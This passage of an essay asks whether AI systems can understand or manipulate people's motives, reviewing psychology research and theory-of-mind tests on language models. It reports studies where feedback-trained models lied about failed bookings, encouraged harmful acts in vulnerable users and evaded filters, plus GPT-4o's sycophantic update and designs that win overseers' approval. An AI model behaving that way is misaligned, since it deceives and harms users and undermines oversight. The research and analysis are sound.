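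It does suggest that some disputes about motives can't be settled by a neutral standard. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and other research in which the values people said they held changed with the order of the questions. Nearly everyone agrees about the chess player, but if two of the official's colleagues disagree about whether she is principled or merely cautious, a system that learned from people like them may have no better way to decide.

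Access to a person's brain might help, but it wouldn't remove the need for assumptions. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a very strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out that she probably has the better cards. Or she may want to charm him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. A record of her thinking could show whether she was calculating odds or studying Bob. But an observer who had only her brain activity would need further assumptions to work out which parts of it stood for cards and which for Bob.

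Another reply is that there may be no hidden fact to find. One reader of Armstrong's essay asked what values a retractable pen has, and suggested that the right answer was "none", because the framework doesn't apply. People do have wants, but these may be less definite than a reward function, which puts an exact score on every action. If the official has never decided how much her career matters compared with the rules, a system that can't find the exact balance isn't missing anything she knows.

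### What people say about their own motives

The second argument for a permanent gap is that people often don't know their own motives, so their answers about them are unreliable. Even the quickest way to find out whether the chess player wanted to win, which is to ask him, could therefore give the wrong answer. The classic statement of this argument is *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one of their studies, shoppers were asked to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position when explaining their choices, and when the researchers asked whether it could have had an effect, nearly all of them said no.

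Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behaviour by applying common-sense theories about why people do things, rather than by reporting anything they have observed in themselves. This is why outsiders tend to offer the same explanations. Ben Newell and David Shanks questioned this reading of the stockings study in a 2014 review. Shoppers may have looked at the stockings from left to right and favoured the latest pair when they saw no difference. If so, a shopper who said she had compared the fabric was describing her own thinking fairly well, and position mattered only because it set the order in which she looked.

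In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues reported a more dramatic result, which they called choice blindness. Participants looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive one. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, in three of the 15 trials the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. Participants missed 87% of these swaps at the time, and 70% remained undetected after the experiment. Some participants justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had.

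The researchers later took the experiment to a supermarket. Shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas, said which they preferred, then tried their favourite again and explained the choice. *Magic on the Menu* describes the double-ended jars, which the experimenters turned over to switch the products. Shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches.

For anyone hoping to learn motives from text, people's explanations are more worrying than the missed swaps. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that researchers compared people's reasons for their real choices with their reasons for choices they had never made, and found no significant difference on measures such as certainty, emotion and level of detail. If these results hold more generally, a system that reads the official's explanation of a refusal may be unable to tell from the wording whether she is reporting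 her reasons or making them up.

*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people were less blind than this. In the experiment, 41 people chose between photographs on a computer, and the researchers swapped eight of each person's choices. Participants reported 56% of the swaps at the time. When the researchers later explained the trick and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet, they correctly identified 84%. Ten people reported no swaps during the experiment but identified as many afterwards as the others did. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight admitted that they had made up reasons for choosing them.

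Grassi and colleagues also measured participants' pupils, which widen with surprise, and found that they widened after swaps whether or not people mentioned them. This is good evidence that people often notice a swap and keep quiet about it, and a second experiment, with faces, supported the same conclusion. But keeping quiet doesn't fully explain the original result, in which most swaps remained undetected even afterwards. The new experiments used no sleight of hand, and participants saw each swapped picture for five seconds before being asked for an explanation.

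The criticism weakens the claim that people don't know what they chose, but it also gives a reason to doubt their explanations. Those eight participants knew, or at least suspected, that they had chosen the other picture, and still gave the experimenter reasons for choosing the one they were shown. People's attitudes can also change after a choice, so a later explanation may not describe the original motive. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* cites studies in which people liked an option more after choosing it and liked the rejected one less. When the official explains her refusal a month later, she may sincerely describe an attitude that she formed after refusing.

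More data of the same kind wouldn't correct such errors. If 500 shoppers all credit the fabric, a model that learns from their explanations will only become more confident that the fabric mattered. But Nisbett and Wilson found the effect of position by counting choices. A system with good records of behaviour could do the same and learn things about people that they don't know themselves. It might also use signals that people don't control. In Grassi and colleagues' first experiment, pupil size alone distinguished swapped from unswapped pictures 65.5% of the time, compared with about 51% for always guessing the more common kind.

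The unreliability of self-reports doesn't by itself show that motives are unknowable, only that one source of evidence is poor. It makes a stronger case for a permanent gap when combined with Armstrong and Mindermann's result that behaviour doesn't reveal motives without assumptions about how people think, because self-reports are an obvious source of those assumptions. A system can still check what the official says against what she does, but both records are open to interpretation.

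### Whether it takes a mind to understand one

The third argument concerns how people understand each other. In 1986 the philosopher Robert Gordon proposed that we do this mainly by using our own mind as a model of the other person's, rather than by applying a theory of how minds work. This view became known as simulation theory, and the philosopher Alvin Goldman developed it further.

On Goldman's version, a colleague predicts what the official will do with a 300-page file late on Friday by imagining that he has her file, her deadline and her wish to go home. He feeds these pretend beliefs and desires into the mental processes he uses to make his own decisions, but doesn't act on the result. If the imagined decision is to leave the file until Monday, he predicts that she will do the same. He doesn't need a theory of how tired officials behave, because he can get tired himself. As the psychologist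 Paul Harris pointed out, you can similarly predict whether another English speaker will find a sentence ungrammatical without knowing the rules of grammar, by checking whether it sounds wrong to you.

Some of the evidence comes from people with brain damage. One patient, known as N.K., felt less disgust than most people do and had trouble recognizing it in other people's faces and voices, although he recognized most other emotions. This suggests that people recognize an emotion partly by using the same mechanisms that let them feel it. An AI system that has never been disgusted, tired or afraid of losing its job has no such mechanisms. If simulating other people's feelings like this were the only way to understand their motives, more data wouldn't help the system.

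The main rival is theory-theory, which holds that people understand minds through a theory they build from evidence. Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman defended it in a 1992 paper, *Why the Child's Theory of Mind Really Is a Theory*. They argued that children revise their ideas about minds much as scientists revise theories, when they meet cases the old ideas don't explain. In one of Gopnik's experiments, children were shown that a sweet box had pencils inside, and many three-year-olds then said they had thought all along that it held pencils. Children make this mistake about their own past beliefs at roughly the same age as they make it about other people's. If they knew their own minds directly and simulated everyone else's, they should find their own beliefs much easier to identify. On Gopnik and Wellman's view, they apply one developing theory to both. If so, a machine could in principle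 learn such a theory too, without having a human mind.

The philosophers Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols raised another problem for simulation, based on mistakes like the one about the stockings. People who hear about that display don't usually predict that shoppers will favour the pair on the right. If they made predictions by simulating the choice in their own minds, they should get this right, because they presumably have the same quirk. Defenders of simulation reply that imagining a row of stockings isn't the same as standing in front of one, so the simulation starts from the wrong inputs. This is plausible, but it also means simulation can fail without the person noticing. Goldman himself came to think that people combine simulation with theory.

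Even if people understand each other mostly by simulation, other methods might still work. Harris's example of a native speaker's ear for English is now evidence that they can, because language models started without one and still learned from text to write grammatical sentences. The models may also be more like us than the argument allows. A model predicts the official's next letter by producing the words that someone like her would write, which is arguably closer to simulating her than to applying a theory about her. Only tests can show whether it uses anything like a causal theory of mind to produce those words.

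Simulation probably gives people an advantage in situations that nobody has written much about. If an office filled with a strange smell, an official's colleague could guess how she would react without having read about a similar case, because he would be reacting to the smell himself. A system that learned about people from examples would have fewer relevant ones to use, and might make mistakes that no person would. But it could also describe the situation to a person and ask what he would do. The system would then benefit from human simulation without simulating anyone itself, though the person's answer would be no more reliable than people's guesses usually are.

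## The view that influence does not need understanding

On the third view, an AI system may not need to understand people's motives to influence them, because it can learn which of its outputs lead to which responses without representing why. Suppose a system has sent thousands of applications to officials who handle grid connections, and they more often approved the ones that began with a one-page summary. The system can then put a summary on every application without knowing whether it saves the officials' time or gives them something to show their managers.

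### Dennett's Martians

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) discusses an extreme version of this idea. He starts from the way people normally predict each other, which he calls the intentional strategy. We treat a person as rational, work out what she ought to believe and want given her situation, and expect her to act on those beliefs to get what she wants. Dennett thinks being a believer just means behaving in ways that this strategy reliably predicts.

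The philosopher Robert Nozick objected with a thought experiment about Martians so good at physics that they can predict events on Wall Street by calculating how all the particles there will move. They know days in advance what ink marks will record the closing prices. We are as simple to them as a thermostat is to an engineer, and they never need to suppose that anyone believes or wants anything.

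Dennett replies that these Martians would be missing something real. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares in General Motors, they predict exactly how his fingers will move as he dials and how his vocal cords will vibrate. But they don't see that countless other movements, by him or by someone else, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market.

He also imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and a human. They hear Mrs Gardner tell a caller on the phone to pick up some wine on the way home with the boss. The human predicts that a car will arrive within an hour and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts this too, but only after calculating, among much else, how the car will slow down at a junction five miles away and so avoid a collision. The human's success looks like magic to the Martian.

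The Martians show that someone could in principle predict people without attributing beliefs to them. They could presumably steer people too, by calculating the effect of every possible message and sending the one that ends with the official's hand signing the form. But no real system could do these calculations, and attributing beliefs to people would greatly reduce the computation needed to influence them. If the Martians worked out that a certain phone call would make the broker buy shares, they would have to start again to find out whether an email with the same news would work. A system with limited computing power needs shortcuts that carry over from one case to the next, and beliefs and desires are very good shortcuts. A system trained to steer people might therefore end up using something like them. Defenders of the third view need evidence that cruder shortcuts are enough.

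### Steering people in three games

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) first recorded people playing simple games under ordinary conditions. They used these records to train recurrent neural networks, which keep a running summary of past events, to predict each player's next choice. The networks were tiny, with at most ten memory cells. The researchers then froze each network and used it as a simulated player to train a second program, the adversary, because training on people directly would have taken far too much time and too many participants. The adversary controlled what the simulated player saw or won, and received a reward when the player made the choices the researchers wanted. Finally, they tested the adversary on new people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks.

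In the first game, players repeatedly chose between a square on the left and one on the right, and won a cent whenever a smiley face appeared. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay. Its aim was to make players favour one square, the target, but it had to assign exactly 25 wins to each square over the whole game, so it couldn't just make the target pay more often. The researchers trained the predictor on records from 484 people and tested the adversary on 157 others. These players chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% or so that equal numbers of wins might have produced.

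In simulated games, the adversary began by making the target pay several times in a row, then made it pay only occasionally once the player favoured it. It assigned wins to the other square when the player was unlikely to choose it, so the player never saw most of them. Some simulated players tended to try the other square once, win nothing and go straight back to the target. The adversary learned to make the other square pay just after they had left it.

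These tactics were specific to people. The adversary trained for humans achieved only 55% against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns from rewards, and an adversary trained for Q-learning achieved 58% against the network that imitated humans.

The second game tested self-control. Players had to press the space bar when they saw a common shape and do nothing when they saw a rare one, which made up 10% of the 350 trials. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes, and it received no information about the individual player or how they were doing. It put more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people made more mistakes. Players averaged 11.7 errors, a small increase over the average of 9.5 when the order was random.

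The third game was about trust. In each of ten rounds, a player received 20 units of money and could invest some of it with the adversary. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the adversary chose how much to send back. One version of the adversary, trained to make as much money as possible, earned significantly more from its 209 human partners than a program that made random repayments. It repaid generously at first, sending back up to 75% when someone had invested very little. Later it cut its repayments sharply, and in the last round it sent back nothing. Another version, trained to make both sides earn about the same, produced a smaller gap in earnings than either the first version or the random program.

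The predictor had learned from the records that people usually invest more after a generous repayment. What it learned looks like an associative theory of mind, and it was enough for the first version to take people's money with a strategy that a human swindler might describe as gaining their trust and then betraying it. Nobody had given the adversary or the predictor any information about trust, or labelled what any player believed or wanted.

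The games made this much easier than it would be in ordinary life. The researchers could assume that players wanted to win money or do the task well, so the adversary didn't have to infer their motives. It also had very few moves to choose from. In the trust game, for example, it had five possible repayments. A system writing to the official could choose from an enormous number of messages, and it would lack information about which outcome she would count as a win.

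### Learning to please users

Language models can already write any of those messages, and companies train them partly on signs of human approval. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what such training could lead to. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had been through safety training and behaved well in nearly all their tests. It talked to simulated users, and a second language model rated its replies from the user's point of view on a scale of 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model to produce more replies like the first group and fewer like the second, then repeated the process.

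Within a few rounds the model was manipulating users. It learned to claim that a flight booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed, because users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it. Sometimes it tried to talk them out of the trip instead, for example by asking if they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. In conversations resembling therapy, it encouraged users to do harmful things they already wanted to do. In one reply, it praised a pharmacist's plan to take medicine from work and sell it to pay for lottery tickets.

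In these first experiments, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapy users respond well to harmful encouragement, and gave the model notes suggesting that these users were gullible or too dependent on it. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in these users and to give appropriate advice to nearly everyone else.

An example shows why training would favour this. Suppose the 2% rate harmful encouragement at 9 and good advice at 5, while everyone else rates them at 2 and 8. A model that gives everyone good advice gets an average rating of 7.94. One that encourages everyone gets 2.14, and one that encourages only the 2% gets 8.02. Encouraging a user raises the expected rating whenever the chance that he belongs to the 2% is above 60%. The model needs only some cue that the chance is this high, even if the cue explains nothing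 about the user.

Another experiment tested this directly. Half the users were open to manipulation and rewarded harmful encouragement. The only sign of this in the notes was that they liked red, while the other users liked blue. The model learned to manipulate the users who liked red, and it learned this faster than when the notes described people as gullible. (Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful.) Liking red doesn't explain why anyone would welcome encouragement to gamble, so the model could choose its targets without knowing what made them vulnerable.

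An AI system could also find its targets by talking to them. When users who were open to manipulation and users who were not began with identical messages and notes, the model had to tell them apart by their replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with the first group and 20% with the second. This is far from perfect, but a system could still find it useful if harming some people by mistake didn't conflict with its goals.

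These experiments show that training on feedback can direct whatever a model has learned towards manipulation, even if nobody intends it. They don't show that a system can influence people with no understanding of them at all. The model had learned from a great deal of human writing before the experiments began, and the encouragement it wrote probably drew on this. The users were also language models playing roles, and they may have been easier to understand than real people.

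The model's explanations did not help reveal what it was doing. When Williams and colleagues let it reason in writing before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good, sometimes by misreading the notes. Filtering the training data didn't reliably solve the problem either. When another model removed conversations it judged harmful, the booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to steer users away from booking at all, which is harder to detect.

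Something similar but milder happened with a real product in April 2025. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later because it was too sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model also encouraged people's anger and urged them to act on impulse.

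OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users before releasing it, and they seemed to like it. A few expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the other results were good. This is useful evidence because the users were real and OpenAI wasn't trying to produce a flatterer. But the update included several changes, and OpenAI says only that the ratings probably amplified the problem. The episode also provides little evidence about more ambitious kinds of influence. A model can please many people with flattery without knowing what each one wants, but pleasing someone isn't the same as getting her to approve a connection she would otherwise refuse.

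Companies can also train systems on what people do, without asking for ratings. Burtell and Woodside describe Xiaoice, a companion chatbot that its developers explicitly optimized for the length of conversations. According to the developers' own study, its conversations averaged 23 turns, compared with nine for text-message conversations between people. The developers could measure conversation length without finding out whether people kept talking out of loneliness, curiosity or boredom.

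### One official and one attempt

All this learning depended on many attempts with quick feedback. Dezfouli and colleagues trained the adversary in the first game for up to 900,000 steps, and Williams and colleagues' model received a rating for every reply. A system trying to get one official's signature may get only one attempt and wait weeks for the result.

The system also learns very little from a single result. Suppose one kind of message persuades 50% of officials and another persuades 40%. The system would need to try each kind on nearly 400 officials to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. If it initially thinks a message is equally likely to be either kind, one official's yes should raise its confidence that the message is the more persuasive kind from 50% to only 56%.

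Long interactions are hard to learn from, even when a system can easily make many attempts. Williams and colleagues trained their model to get good ratings over as many as ten turns of conversation. The training was so unstable that the model became no more harmful than when trained over one or two. They attribute this to their training method and expect better methods to succeed. But a six-month plan to win over the official would involve many more steps, and the system would have trouble telling which of them had worked.

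The natural reply is that a system can learn on other people and then use the skill on someone new. A confidence trickster may get only one chance with each victim, but he has practised on the earlier ones. Dezfouli and colleagues' experiments provide evidence of such transfer. The adversary steered people it had not encountered before, and in the self-control game it used the same method of ordering the shapes for everyone.

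In the game with two squares, the adversary achieved 76% against the simulated players but only 70% against real ones. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the new players may have differed from those in the original records. They also warn that the predictor learned from ordinary play and may be wrong about the unusual situations that an adversary creates. Both problems could arise with the official, who may differ from most officials and may never have dealt with anything like the system's approach.

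There is also some evidence of transfer between situations. Williams and colleagues found that a model trained to manipulate users in one setting often behaved harmfully in others. But this is clearer evidence that the willingness to manipulate transfers than that the skill does. Neither set of experiments tested a one-time attempt to change an important decision by someone who had time to think and colleagues to consult. Even in the trust game, the adversary had ten rounds with each person and could adjust as it went.

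Methods that don't depend on who is listening should transfer best. One candidate is high claim density, or putting many fact-checkable claims into a conversation. Moore and colleagues' conclusion that language models persuade people without planning theory of mind also fits this reply. But general methods might still fail on the official.

The system could also practise on a simulation of the official, much as the adversary practised on simulated players, but this would help only if the simulation responded as she would. If she refuses anything that might embarrass her old boss, the simulation has to refuse it too. The system wouldn't need to understand her, but only because the simulation already contained the relevant facts about her, which somebody would have had to find out.

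### Building systems without models of people

Some researchers have suggested deliberately keeping knowledge of people out of AI systems. Kumar and Garrabrant, who both had positions at MIRI, argued for this in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They use "human models" to mean a system's models of what people want or approve of, and of how people think and behave. They want researchers to put more effort into safe designs that work without such models, though they don't propose giving them up entirely.

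Their first reason is that a system that knows what people approve of is harder to check. Suppose experts review an AI's plan for a new city's transport network. In this invented example, half of the plans the AI might produce are good, and 90% of the good ones look good to the experts. If the AI knows nothing about the experts, perhaps only 10% of its bad plans look good to them, so a plan that looks good has a 90% chance of being good. If it has learned what impresses them, 80% of its bad plans might look good, and the chance falls to 53%. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers, which makes his mark a worse guide to how well he knows the subject.

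They also worry about programming mistakes. If programmers accidentally reverse the sign of a system's goal, it will work against whatever it was supposed to promote. That is probably worse if the goal was about human wishes than if it was about solving puzzles. A system that can predict how people will react also needs only a small change to use those predictions to manipulate people.

Kumar and Garrabrant admit that keeping knowledge of people out of an AI system has large drawbacks. A system that knows nothing about what people want is hard to use, because people can rarely state everything they care about. It might be very good at proving theorems, but someone would still have to work out how to use the theorems to make the future better. Knowledge of people is also hard to keep out. A transport network is designed for people, and even an abstract puzzle contains some information about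 its designer. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that an AI trained in a computer-generated world would be less likely to model humans than one trained on human text and video. Chatbots are built from human text, so this approach would mean giving up most of what makes them useful.

If influence doesn't need understanding, the proposal also protects people less. A transport planner that began with no information about humans would get some every time the experts accepted or rejected a plan. From enough decisions, it could learn that they accept plans more often when they include a certain kind of map, just as Williams and colleagues' model learned what to say to people who liked red. Kumar and Garrabrant foresee part of this problem, noting that if developers keep rejecting plans with visible flaws and adjusting the system, they may end up with one whose flaws they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant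 consider this less worrying than a system that models its judges, because the pressure to fool people is weaker and comes less often. But that depends on keeping human feedback rare. If developers trained the system on millions of approvals, leaving human writing out of its training data would do much less to stop it learning how to win approval.

Withholding information about people from an AI system would still make it harder for the system to start influencing them. A model trained on millions of letters and novels can make a reasonable first guess at what might persuade a grid official. A system with no information about people would have to learn by trial and error, and the officials it practised on might notice and report it.

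## Do language models reason about minds or match patterns?

A language model that correctly answers a question about a story's characters may have used a causal theory of mind, or it may have relied on the story's resemblance to others in its training data. If it relies on resemblance, it could fail with the grid official if her situation were unfamiliar. Most research on this question uses written tests, in which a model reads a short story and answers questions about the characters. Researchers then change the story and check whether the answers change as they should.

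### The bag with the wrong label

The psychologist Michal Kosinski started the current dispute in February 2023 with his paper *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*. He gave false-belief stories to models of different ages and sizes. The older ones failed, but the newest version of GPT-3.5 did about as well as nine-year-old children. Kosinski suggested that the ability had emerged as a by-product of better language skills. In the version he published in 2024, a model got credit for a story only if it also answered seven related versions correctly, including some in which the character's belief was true. On this stricter test, GPT-3.5 solved 20% of the tasks and GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-old children.

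Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, took Kosinski's original stories and changed small details. One of them looked like this:

| | Original story | Altered story |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | Sam finds an unfamiliar bag. It holds popcorn, but the label says "chocolate". She can't see into the bag, and she reads the label. | Sam finds an unfamiliar bag of clear plastic. It holds popcorn, which anyone can see, but the label says "chocolate". She reads the label. |
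| What Sam should think is in the bag | Chocolate | Popcorn |
| Probability GPT-3.5 gave to "chocolate" | 99% | 95% |

GPT-3.5 made the same mistake when the story said that Sam couldn't read (98%), that a friend had told her about the popcorn and she believed the friend (97%), and even that she had filled the bag and written the label herself (87%). Ullman also altered a story like the one about Sally and Anne, in which John puts a cat in a basket and Mark moves it to a box while John is out. GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that John would look in the basket. But in a version where both men leave and return, Ullman asked where Mark thought the cat was, and GPT-3.5 gave the basket a probability of 99%, although Mark had moved the cat himself.

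Some answers depended on details that have nothing to do with minds. Ullman told GPT-3.5 that Sam was delighted to find the clear bag, then asked what Sam loves eating. The model favoured popcorn. An earlier version of his paper had reported the opposite, apparently because he had typed two spaces before one of the sentences.

Kosinski had argued that we must either accept that the models have a theory of mind or reconsider the tests psychologists use on people. Ullman rejects this choice. He thinks the significance of a right answer depends on how the test-taker probably reached it. A language model may have learned from hundreds of accounts of the Sally and Anne test, which a four-year-old hasn't read. As an analogy, he describes a machine that gets 100 small multiplications right but fails on 213 × 261. It would score about 99%, but the one failure suggests that it memorized the small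 products and never learned to multiply.

### Comparisons with people

James Strachan and colleagues compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 with 1,907 people in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024). According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review that appears to describe this study, GPT-4 matched people on false beliefs and outperformed them on irony and other non-literal speech. It did badly on stories about faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful without knowing a relevant fact. GPT-4 tended to reply that the story left it unclear whether the speaker knew. When the researchers asked instead whether the speaker was more likely to have known or not, it nearly always got the answer right. It had apparently made the inference but been too cautious to commit to it.

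*SimpleToM* (2024), by Yuling Gu and colleagues, found a gap that matters more for influence. In one of its two-sentence stories, a tin of crisps contains mould, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the till. GPT-4o nearly always correctly answered that Mary didn't know about the mould. But it was right only about half the time when asked to predict what such characters would do, such as whether Mary would pay for the crisps or report the mould. Reminding it of its earlier answer and prompting it to reason about what the character knew raised its accuracy to over 90%. A system with the same weakness might correctly identify that the official thinks the local grid is full and still fail to predict that she will refuse.

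*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) examined how much of this ability a system could get from language alone. The study tested 41 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 192 short passages. In each, a character puts an object somewhere and another character moves it, sometimes while the first is watching and sometimes while he is away. Only 14 models responded reliably to whether the first character had seen the move. The best ones chose the right place 74.5% of the time, and the average was 56.4%. GPT-3 had also scored 74.5% in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022).

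The 613 adults who took the test scored 82.7%. They did better than any of the models but still got about one in six of these simple questions wrong. An occasional failure therefore can't show that a model has no theory of mind, unless we are willing to say the same about people.

People also seem to rely on some of the same verbal patterns as the models. Both people and models were more likely to choose the object's original place when the last sentence used "John thinks" rather than "John looks". Trott and colleagues suggest that people often use "thinks" when a belief may be false. The effect in people was almost exactly as large as in the typical model, so exposure to language could explain it. But whether John had seen the move affected people's answers much more than any model's.

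Most of these models were small. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in size, and Trott and colleagues left out the leading closed models, which they thought might do better. Their results are therefore better evidence of what a small model can learn from language than of what the best models can do.

### Altered stories and newer models

Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind*, expanded Ullman's handful of examples into 1,088 questions. They wrote seven basic false-belief stories and changed them in up to ten ways. Five of the changes came from Ullman, and the others included irrelevant details, a known trickster and objects that move automatically. They gave each question to six open-weight models released in 2023 and 2024, both with and without chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate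 steps before answering.

Without the written steps, the models averaged 67% on the unaltered stories, 39% when the container was transparent, and 33% when the object was on the container instead of in it. Choosing at random between the two places would average 50%, so the models seem to have favored the answer that is right in the classic story. The best of them, Llama 3 70B, got every unaltered question right but only 43% of those about transparent containers.

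Writing out the steps raised the models' average accuracy to 90% on the unaltered stories and from 36% to 61% on the stories about the trickster, but it made some other results worse. In one story, Esther receives a gift box with a card from her parents saying they are sure she will like the present. She has told them that the only sweets she enjoys are chocolate truffles, so she should expect truffles, although the box contains liquorice. Writing out the steps lowered average accuracy on stories like this from 38% to 26%.

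These figures are imprecise because each score for a given model and kind of change seems to rest on at most 14 answers, so a single answer can move it by seven points. Nickel and colleagues also had no results from people on the altered stories, and they left out reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Their method depended on dictating the form of the steps, but such models usually produce steps in their own form.

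De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) did test reasoning models in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, comparing GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok-3-mini and a version of Claude with its reasoning on and off. The models might have learned Ullman's stories from their training data, so the researchers wrote new ones on the same principles. In one, a see-through cardboard shoe box contains toys but is labelled "nike shoes".

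With reasoning on, Claude answered every question correctly for five of the seven altered stories, but it scored 70% on the same five with reasoning off. In one case it first said that a man who had put toys in a box and labelled it himself would believe his own misleading label, then corrected its answer when the researchers asked why. The table compares the results for five of Ullman's changes.

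| Change to the story | GPT-3.5 (Ullman) | Llama 3 70B with written steps (Nickel and colleagues) | Claude with reasoning on (de Haan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The container is transparent | Wrong | 57% right | Right about a labelled box, wrong about a moved object |
| The character can't read | Wrong | 38% right | Right |
| The character wrote the misleading label | Wrong | 43% right | Right |
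| The object is on the container, not in it | Wrong | 40% right | Wrong |
| The question is about the person who moved the object | Wrong | 93% right | No score reported |

Most of the failures Ullman found therefore look like weaknesses of a particular generation of models. No model fully solved the remaining two. In one new story, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, and Lin moves it to the top of a suitcase. The models said that when Adu came back, he would look for it on the chest. De Haan and colleagues think the right answer is the suitcase, because the flower is in plain view. They suggest the models fail because they can't picture the room. Similarly, *Understanding Large Language Models* points out that a model trained only on language has never seen a transparent bag.

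This explanation is only partly convincing. The reasoning models correctly predicted what Jake would believe about the see-through shoe box, but that story states that the contents are visible. In the flower story, the models had to infer that the flower was visible. The question is also ambiguous. In Ullman's version, John looked around the room, but de Haan and colleagues left out any such sentence. When Adu walks through the door, he presumably still thinks the flower is on the chest. A person might give the same "wrong" answer as the models, and the researchers didn't test any people.

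De Haan and colleagues doubt that reasoning models have a new kind of social understanding. They think earlier models could already find the right answers but were easily thrown off by odd wording. A model that gets a question right in 30% of attempts, for example, has a 97% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts. If training raises its success on a single attempt to 95%, the improvement looks like a new skill, although the model could already produce the answer. Other researchers have found this pattern in reasoning models more generally. De Haan and colleagues didn't measure it, because that would require many attempts by the same model before and after the training. Even if they are right, a system that reliably does what it used to manage about one time in three is much more useful to someone who wants to influence an official.

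Reasoning can also make a model too quick to attribute false beliefs. De Haan and colleagues discuss benchmark results from 2025 in which o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, answered every false-belief question correctly but only 36% of the questions about characters whose beliefs were true. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length, scored 39% on false beliefs and 81% on true ones. Letting another reasoning model, o3-mini, think harder raised its score on false beliefs from 63% to nearly 100% but lowered its score on true beliefs from 66% to 29%. A model that often expects a false belief can do very well on false-belief tests without tracking what anyone knows. If such a model were dealing with the official, it might keep correcting a mistake she hasn't made.

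### Fruit and films

A model could get individual stories right by learning a separate rule for each type of story, so correct answers wouldn't prove that it has a causal theory of mind. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests whether a single theory underlies the model's answers. A model with such a theory should make equivalent predictions in equivalent situations, and its explanations of behaviour should fit its predictions.

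The study used two simple scenarios. In one, a man called Jason stands next to a closed box, and there is a basket about 50 steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both. Given what Jason likes and what he thinks is in each container, GPT-4o had to predict which one he would open. Under the study's rules, he should walk to the basket only if he thinks the box contains nothing but a fruit he dislikes. In the other scenario, a visitor to a film festival chooses between a film that starts in five minutes and one that starts in 90. Each film is action, romance or both, and the drawback of the second option is a longer wait instead of a walk.

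In the fruit world, GPT-4o's predictions matched a model that combined beliefs, desires and costs better than they matched simpler models. But its predictions in the two worlds correlated at only 0.48, although a single theory should give almost the same pattern in both. When GPT-4o was asked to infer the mental states behind an action, its guesses about beliefs correlated at 0.78 between the worlds and its guesses about desires at 0.18.

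The researchers then checked whether the explanations agreed with the predictions. Suppose GPT-4o explains that Jason walked to the basket because he likes oranges and thinks the box contains only apples. If it is then told that he has those likes and beliefs, it should predict that he walks to the basket. It didn't do this reliably in either world. If a system explained the official's refusal by her fear for her career, but then predicted that an official with that fear would approve, the explanation wouldn't help it plan what to say to her.

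The two worlds are not quite equivalent, though. If a box contains both fruits, Jason can take the one he likes, but someone who watches an action-romance film has to sit through the romance. A visitor who dislikes romance could sensibly wait for a pure action film, but under the study's rules he should go to the mixed one that starts sooner. Of the 27 combinations of beliefs and desires, four would send Jason across the room, but six might reasonably lead the visitor to wait. A perfectly consistent person who answered this way would get a correlation of only about 0.78 between the worlds. This could explain some of the difference between GPT-4o's predictions in the two worlds, but not the inconsistency within each one.

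It is also unclear how far the result applies to newer systems. In November 2024, Muchovej and colleagues tested only the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which answered without writing any reasoning first. They expect other models to fail too, but say future ones might develop a theory of mind. A reasoning model could at least apply the same written rule to fruit and films, so it would be a fairer test of whether the failure lasts.

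### Training on the tests

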